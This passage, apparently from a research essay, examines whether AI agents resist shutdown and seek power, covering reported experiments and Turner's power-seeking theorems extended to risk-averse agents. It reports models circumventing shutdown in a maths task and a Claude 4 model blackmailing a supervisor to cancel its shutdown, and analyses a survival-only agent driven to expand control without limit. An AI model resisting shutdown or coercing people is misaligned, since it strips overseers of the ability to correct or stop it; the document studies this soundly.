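Experiments from 2025 and 2026 show that some language models sometimes interfere with a shutdown. Thorstad describes one by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, in which thirteen models worked through a list of maths problems. Partway through, they learned that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models usually found a way to keep answering. An instruction to allow the shutdown almost eliminated this behaviour in two of them, but the third kept resisting in most trials until it received a much stronger instruction.

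In another experiment, by Lynch and colleagues, a Claude 4 model learned from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

Researchers disagree about whether such behaviour shows a model trying to preserve itself or only trying to finish the task someone gave it. Thorstad finds the original result in the maths experiment unsurprising, because the models had instructions to complete a task and no reason to think the shutdown would do more than interrupt it.

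A team at Google DeepMind found that telling three leading models exactly how to comply eliminated the resistance. It also disappeared when the team told the models that the shutdown would wipe them so a more capable system could replace them. A model that valued its own survival should have resisted that shutdown most, so the result favours the task-completion explanation. Unclear instructions are a less convincing explanation for the blackmail, although that scenario was artificial.

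However, task completion isn't an entirely reassuring explanation. The agent in the survival bandit doesn't have survival as a goal in itself either. It avoids termination because termination ends its reward, and a model that blocks a shutdown to finish its work behaves in much the same way. The explanation matters mainly because it suggests a remedy. Clearer instructions may be enough for a model that has misunderstood its priorities, but probably not for one whose goal is to keep running.

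An experimenter could test this by scheduling the shutdown for after the task, or by promising that another model would finish the work. If the model still resisted, task completion would be a poor explanation. Thorstad also warns that the maths experiment involved a single kind of task and no serious harm, so it is weak evidence about whether a model would resist shutdown in a catastrophe.

These experiments also leave open whether a model takes bigger risks when it can't prevent its shutdown. An experimenter could give a model control of a user's money, tell it that it will be shut down after one more decision, and see whether it gambles more than a model that expects to continue.

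## Whether power-seeking theorems cover ruin-averse agents

Experiments on shutdown can only test models that already exist. Two mathematical papers present more general theorems, meant to show that most goals an agent could have would make it avoid shutdown. If the theorems also hold for ruin-averse agents, this kind of caution does not protect against power-seeking. If they don't, an agent might be cautious without seeking power, and one has to work out what each cautious objective leads to.

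### Counting reward functions

Turner and colleagues study finite Markov decision processes that the agent can observe completely. They fix the environment, leave the reward function open, and work out which actions are optimal for most reward functions. Their formula for the power of a state s is

$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal D}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal D}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big]$$

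Here R is a reward function drawn from a distribution D, and V* is the highest discounted return the agent can expect from s. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for already being in s, which the agent can't change. The fraction in front turns the total into an average per step.

Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. An absorbing state, which the agent can never leave, has a power of 1/2, because the agent receives the same reward forever and that reward averages 1/2. A state from which the agent can move to either of two absorbing states has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two rewards. With nine absorbing states to choose from, the power is 9/10.

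The main argument relies on symmetry. Suppose an agent can go left to one end state or right to two others. Swapping the reward of the left end state with that of one on the right turns any reward function that makes left the best choice into one that makes right the best choice. When Turner and colleagues write that "most" reward functions favour going right, they mean that among all the ways to shuffle any reward function's values among the states, at least as many favour right as favour left.

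The power-seeking result about shutdown concerns agents that maximise average reward over an endless run. It applies when the agent can reach several states where it could stay forever, one of which is shutdown. If the rewards in any reward function are shuffled among states, at least as many of the shuffled versions favour ending up somewhere else as favour ending up in shutdown. Because the agent can't leave shutdown, ending up somewhere else means never entering it. The same result applies to any single spot where a robot might idle, but the robot can pass through that spot and still end up somewhere else.

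A small example gives exact odds. Suppose the agent can move in one step to shutdown or to any of k other end states, and all the rewards are independent draws from the same continuous distribution. Each of the k + 1 states is equally likely to have the highest reward, so shutdown is best with probability

$$\frac{1}{k+1}$$

Shutdown is as likely to be best as any other single end state, so the chance that it is best is 33% with two other end states, 10% with nine and 1% with 99. The agent usually avoids shutdown only because there are many alternatives.

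Seeking power isn't always optimal, even by this definition. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, an agent can go to a junction that gives access to three end states or go directly to a junction that leads to two of them. With rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, the junctions have powers of 3/4 and 2/3. But the direct route is optimal in two-thirds of cases, because going through the more powerful junction would only be a detour.

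The theorem also has little to do with control over other people. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that they don't yet formally understand when policies that seek power in their sense disempower other agents. The theorem most directly supports the worry that agents will resist shutdown.

### Decision rules other than optimisation

Real agents rarely find the best policy. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with a weaker condition called retargetability. A decision rule takes an adjustable input, such as a list of utilities. The rule is retargetable from a set of outcomes A to a set B if, whenever an input makes it favour A, shuffling that input can make it favour B. If n different shuffles do this and never produce the same input twice, at least n times as many inputs favour B as favour A.

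Turner and Tadepalli use the video game Pac-Man as an example. The player can run into a ghost and die, or survive and reach a cherry or an apple. Suppose the three outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order. The table shows how many of the six possible orders make each rule more likely to choose a fruit than the ghost.

| Decision rule | Fruit more likely | Equally likely | Ghost more likely |
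|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the most valuable outcome | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Choose the least valuable outcome | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Choose at random among outcomes worth at least 3 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Choose at random among all three | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Always choose the ghost | 0 | 0 | 6 |

Every rule except the last is retargetable. Even an agent that tries to do as badly as possible usually avoids the ghost, because either fruit could be the worst outcome. Turner and Tadepalli prove a similar result for any rule that depends only on the expected utilities of the available options, if the options are symmetrical enough.

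Retargetability alone does not make an agent protect itself. In the adventure game Montezuma's Revenge, the player starts with five possible moves. If every move except climbing down is fatal, an agent rewarded for the moves themselves will choose a fatal one for four-fifths of the ways to shuffle the rewards. Most shuffles favour survival only when the rewards attach to later outcomes, because a living player can reach more outcomes than a dead one.

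### Extending the theorems to risk-averse agents

As of October 2026, no published theorem appears to prove or refute these tendencies for risk-sensitive objectives. In 2025, Jarne Ornia and colleagues proved under what conditions the threat of termination makes an agent cautious or reckless, but not whether it makes the agent seek power.

Clark's 2026 argument about human override comes closer to covering ruin-averse agents. Clark notes that a chance of being overridden lowers the value of the agent's plans under any strictly increasing utility function, including a concave one. Concavity would change how large the losses from resisting must be to deter the agent, and Clark doesn't calculate those thresholds.

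The published proofs can still be checked against risk-averse objectives, most easily for an agent that applies a concave function g to the utility of each outcome. If u is the list of utilities, this agent acts like an ordinary expected-utility maximiser whose list is g(u). Applying g and then shuffling the list gives the same result as shuffling it first. Turner and Tadepalli's theorem holds for every list of utilities, so it covers this agent too, wherever the environment meets the theorem's conditions.

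That includes agents with CARA or logarithmic utility over final outcomes. Their caution makes no difference in the small example, where every outcome is certain. Applying g doesn't change which outcome has the highest utility, so shutdown is still best with probability 1/(k + 1).

Caution affects an agent's choices only when some options are gambles, and gambles can violate the theorem's conditions. Suppose that staying on carries a 10% chance of a wreck, whichever end state the agent aims for, while shutting down has a certain outcome. The theorem applies only if some shuffle of the states turns the shutdown option into one of the others, and no shuffle can turn a certain outcome into a gamble. Turner and colleagues warn that irregular randomness in an environment can make their symmetry condition hard to satisfy.

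In this example, we can directly calculate how often shutdown is the best choice if we assume that the rewards for shutdown, the wreck and the k other end states are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. A risk-neutral agent compares shutdown with the average result of each gamble. An extremely risk-averse agent, such as one with CARA utility and a very large α, compares shutdown with the worst result of each gamble. The table shows the results for shutdown.

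| Other end states | No risk of a wreck | 10% risk, risk-neutral agent | 10% risk, extremely risk-averse agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 35% | 58% |
| 9 | 10% | 14% | 51% |
| 99 | 1% | 6% | 50% |

The risk-neutral agent still usually avoids shutdown, but the extremely cautious one accepts it about half the time. The 99 attractive end states make little difference to the cautious agent because it judges every plan by the possible wreck. Caution weakens the tendency to avoid shutdown here because shutdown is the safe option. It would strengthen that tendency if staying on were safe and shutdown were risky.

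### Caution about total reward

Many risk-sensitive objectives apply a concave function to the total reward of a run. Turner and colleagues' proof does not directly cover these objectives because it relies on a policy's value being a sum of state rewards, each weighted by how often the agent is expected to visit that state.

The expected number of visits to each state is not enough to predict a risk-averse agent's choice. Suppose a run lasts two steps, and each step gives a reward of 1 in state a and 0 in state b. One policy visits a and then b. Another tosses a coin and spends both steps in a or both in b. Each policy visits each state once on average, so a risk-neutral agent values both at 1. But the coin toss leads to a total of 2 or 0, so a risk-averse agent prefers the first policy, which always gets 1.

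Turner and Tadepalli allow an outcome to be a whole run, but their result would then hold for most utility functions over runs, and not necessarily for most reward functions over states. Their theorem would shuffle utilities among runs, and some of the shuffled utilities would no longer describe an agent that adds up rewards. For example, suppose state a has a higher reward than state b. Swapping the utilities of the runs "a, a" and "a, b" would make "a, b" better than "b, a", although both have the same total reward.

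A more careful version of the swap avoids this difficulty. Let A be the plans that lead to shutdown and B the plans that avoid it. Suppose that swapping some pairs of states turns every plan in A into a plan in B, with the same probabilities for every matching run. Let V_R(A) be the best score the agent can get from a plan in A under reward function R, and let R′ be R with the same states' rewards swapped. If R favours shutdown, then

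$$V_{R'}(B)\ \ge\ V_R(A)\ >\ V_R(B)\ \ge\ V_{R'}(A)$$

The first step holds because B contains a copy of each plan in A, and the copy has the same distribution of total reward once the rewards are moved to match. The last step holds for the same reason in reverse. So R′ favours avoiding shutdown, and at least as many shuffled reward functions favour avoiding it as favour entering it.

This extension is an unpublished deduction from the published argument. It works for any objective that depends only on the distribution of total reward, including CARA utility and the average of the worst 5% of cases. But the symmetry has to hold between whole distributions of runs, which is a stronger condition than symmetry between average visits to states. Environments with many irregular risks are unlikely to have this symmetry.

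Kelly's objective is easier to handle when each state multiplies the agent's wealth by a fixed factor above zero. The logarithms of these factors add up along a run, so an agent that maximises long-run growth is maximising an ordinary average reward. Turner and colleagues' theorem covers this agent without extension. For most ways of assigning growth factors to states, the growth-optimal policy avoids any given terminal state.

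### When one state always counts as ruin

The theorem relies on shuffling rewards among states. If ruin always has the lowest reward, swapping its reward with another state's gives an agent that is no longer ruin-averse. Turner and Tadepalli's definition allows such a restriction, but every shuffle in the argument must respect it. The shuffles then have to leave ruin in place, so the theorem applies only to the remaining states.

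If shutdown is one of those remaining states, the odds stay the same as in the small example, because adding a ruinous state that the agent never chooses doesn't affect whether shutdown is better than the k other end states. If the objective counts shutdown itself as ruin, the agent avoids shutdown whenever it can. This follows directly from the objective, so no counting argument is needed.

Fixing the value of shutdown can also make an agent more likely to avoid it. For an agent that maximises growth, shutdown might mean that its wealth stops changing, which is best only if every alternative shrinks its wealth. If each of nine other end states is independently as likely to grow wealth as to shrink it, shutdown is best with probability 1/2⁹, or about 0.2%, compared with 10% if all ten states were equally likely to be best.

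A cap on the risk of ruin can have the opposite effect. Suppose shutdown always meets the cap, but only two of the nine other end states do. The agent then chooses among three end states, and shutdown is best with probability 33%. The counting argument still applies to the permitted end states, but a strict cap leaves fewer of them.

The theorems are harder to apply to an agent that minimises risk before considering reward. Suppose the chance of ruin is 0.5% if the agent does its ordinary job, 0.2% if it accepts shutdown and 0.1% if it takes control from its operators. It will take control however we shuffle its other rewards. If the risk from accepting shutdown were only 0.05%, it would accept shutdown under every shuffle. Like the rule that always chooses the ghost, this agent isn't retargetable between these options.

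Turner and Tadepalli note that their results do not cover decision rules that aren't retargetable. An agent that puts safety first falls outside the theorem, but we can't infer from this whether it will seek control. It will do so under all its reward functions or under none of them, depending on which option is safest.

### An agent that wants only to survive

The purest ruin-averse agent maximises its chance of never being ruined and has no other goal. Let V(s) be the best chance of avoiding ruin forever from state s. It satisfies

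$$V(s)=\max_a \sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s'),\qquad V(\text{ruin})=0$$

where a is the agent's action and s′ the next state. If the agent can certainly reach a place where nothing can ever ruin it, V equals 1. More control can't improve on that, so the agent is indifferent among all the plans that keep it perfectly safe. A robot that could lock itself in an indestructible garage would have no reason to take over the street outside.

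Few places are perfectly safe. If the chance of ruin at step t is h_t, the chance of surviving forever is

$$\prod_{t=1}^{\infty}(1-h_t)$$

As long as no single step is certain to be fatal, this product is above zero only if the hazards add up to a finite total. Suppose more control makes the agent safer, so that its hazard at each step is 1% divided by its amount of control. The table shows what happens if its control grows in different ways.

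| Amount of control at successive steps | Total of all hazards | Chance of surviving forever |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, … | Unlimited | 0% |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, … | Unlimited | 0% |
| 1, 4, 9, 16, … | 1.6% | 98.4% |
| 1, 2, 4, 8, … | 2.0% | 98.0% |

To have any chance of surviving forever, this agent has to expand its control faster and faster, without limit. This is a much stronger motive to gain control than the theorems establish, and it comes entirely from ruin avoidance.

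If there is a limit to how much control the agent can get, ruin is eventually certain. Every plan then has a value of zero to an agent that cares only about surviving forever, so it is indifferent again. But an agent that cares only about surviving for a finite time still wants more control, although the gains get smaller. Its chance of surviving 100 steps is 37% with one unit of control, 90% with ten, 99.0% with 100 and 99.9% with 1,000. An agent with other goals would at some point find better uses for its effort, as Dutta's model of bankruptcy suggests, but this agent has no other goals.

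The counting theorems don't capture this motive. In a world with one ruinous end state and several safe ones, the survival-only objective gives a reward of 0 for ruin and 1 for every other state. Only one shuffling of these rewards gives the agent a strict reason to avoid ruin. The others move the zero to a safe state, so ruin ties with the remaining safe states and the agent has no objection to it. The theorem therefore holds in this case, but almost nothing follows from it about an agent that wants to survive.

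If ruin instead means the owner's bankruptcy, and other risks to the owner are negligible, shutdown is perfectly safe. The agent would then switch itself off rather than do a job with even a tiny risk of bankrupting the owner, which would make it harmless but useless.

### How strong the tendencies are

Gallow's *Instrumental divergence* (2024) uses decision theory to examine an agent with randomly chosen desires. Gallow finds that the agent will tend to prefer choices that leave less to chance, protect its present desires and give it more choices later. But, as Clark reports, he finds no bias towards self-preservation, and he concludes that we shouldn't consider the agent more likely than not to choose what promotes its survival.

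One way to get even odds in the small example is to let shutdown lead to several outcomes. Turner and colleagues' result compares a single terminal state with the alternatives, but the world goes on after an agent stops. Suppose an agent cares about the world it leaves behind and can arrange it in m different ways before shutting down. With independent rewards as before, some form of shutdown is best with probability m/(m + k), which is one half when m equals k.

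Whether this is realistic depends on how much an agent could still achieve after shutdown. A robot that has already written its owner's instructions for next year loses less by stopping than one that must carry them out itself. Turner and colleagues' Pac-Man model includes several game-over screens, since each one shows the final position, but a player who stays alive can reach thousands of other end states.

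The answer also depends on how one spreads probability over possible goals. Gallow said in an online discussion that this choice of distribution was the natural place to object to his argument, and that he had picked the most natural one he could find. He also had no idea which bias would prevail in a particular decision. Clark's argument about goals that take time doesn't depend on such a distribution, but it leaves open how strong the incentive is.

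Gallow's bias towards leaving less to chance arises even without risk aversion, and a ruin-averse agent has a further reason to reduce uncertainty when some of it could end in ruin. It could do this by controlling its surroundings, but also by buying insurance or declining a risky job, so the bias doesn't by itself lead to control over people.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Christian Tarsney finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but doubts that it helps much in predicting what agents will do, because we often can't rank an agent's options by power without knowing what the agent wants. The claim is more predictive for an agent with a good chance of gaining almost absolute power. If we know that an agent wants to avoid ruin, some rankings become easier, because we can compare options by how much they reduce the risk of ruin.

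Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that claims about instrumental convergence need an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. For an agent that aims only to survive, the obvious account is that an action promotes the goal if it raises the probability of survival. The right account is less obvious for an agent that balances survival against several other aims.

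Researchers also disagree about whether an agent would protect its goals. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that rationality about means doesn't require an agent to preserve its ends, because once an agent has abandoned a goal, it isn't failing to pursue a goal it still has. If they are right, an agent needn't treat retraining as ruin just because retraining would change what it wants. It still could if its objective explicitly counted the loss of its present goal.

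### From possible goals to trained agents

A theorem about most reward functions might not apply to the one a developer chooses. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that developers try to specify good rewards rather than picking them at random, but think it may be hard to find ones that avoid harmful power-seeking. Turner (2022) goes further in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* and suggests that a very intelligent agent would very probably resist correction, because most goals conflict with ours. This extrapolates from the theorems, which concern idealised environments and don't measure how often real developers choose such goals.

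Turner's dissertation also describes attainable utility preservation, an objective designed to be an exception. The agent is rewarded for its task but penalized for any gain or loss in its ability to do a range of other tasks. A robot would therefore have a reason to avoid both breaking itself and stockpiling batteries, which is close to what separability requires.

This method produced cautious behaviour in small grid worlds and in more complex simulations based on Conway's Game of Life, but Turner does not claim that it reliably prevents power-seeking. Shutdown removes an agent's abilities, so the penalty could discourage the agent from accepting it. A developer could avoid this by measuring changes against what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, because the agent would then incur no penalty for letting a planned shutdown go ahead.

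A trained agent might not pursue its reward function. Turner and Tadepalli warn in a footnote that reward changes a network during training but doesn't guarantee that the network will try to maximise reward in new situations. An agent trained with Kelly's logarithmic reward might learn to place small bets without becoming averse to ruin in general. The theorem would then have to apply to the training process, with the reward function as its adjustable input.

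Turner and Tadepalli expect better training methods to be more retargetable. DQN, an early deep-learning method for playing Atari games, never learned to leave the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, so changing the reward couldn't direct it to anything outside that room. Go-Explore, a later method that explores far better, probably could learn to fetch different items in different rooms. By this reasoning, current agents may seem safe partly because they aren't yet capable enough to carry out plans that require power. Turner and Tadepalli describe the step from there to dangerous real-world agents as speculation.

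Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár tried in 2023 to extend the argument to goals agents learn in training. Many different goals can fit the same training record but differ in situations that never came up. They argue that an agent with one of these goals is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. Clark points out that this result is an analysis, not an experiment, and that it assumes the agent learns some goal consistent with its training.

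Whether the counting argument applies to a ruin-averse agent would depend on what its training included. If the agent often went bankrupt in training but was never shut down, it would learn a great deal about the value of bankruptcy and nothing about the value of shutdown, so the argument could still apply to shutdown. If training also included many shutdowns that left the owner's money safe and did not reduce the agent's reward, fewer of the goals that fit its training would give it a reason to resist shutdown.
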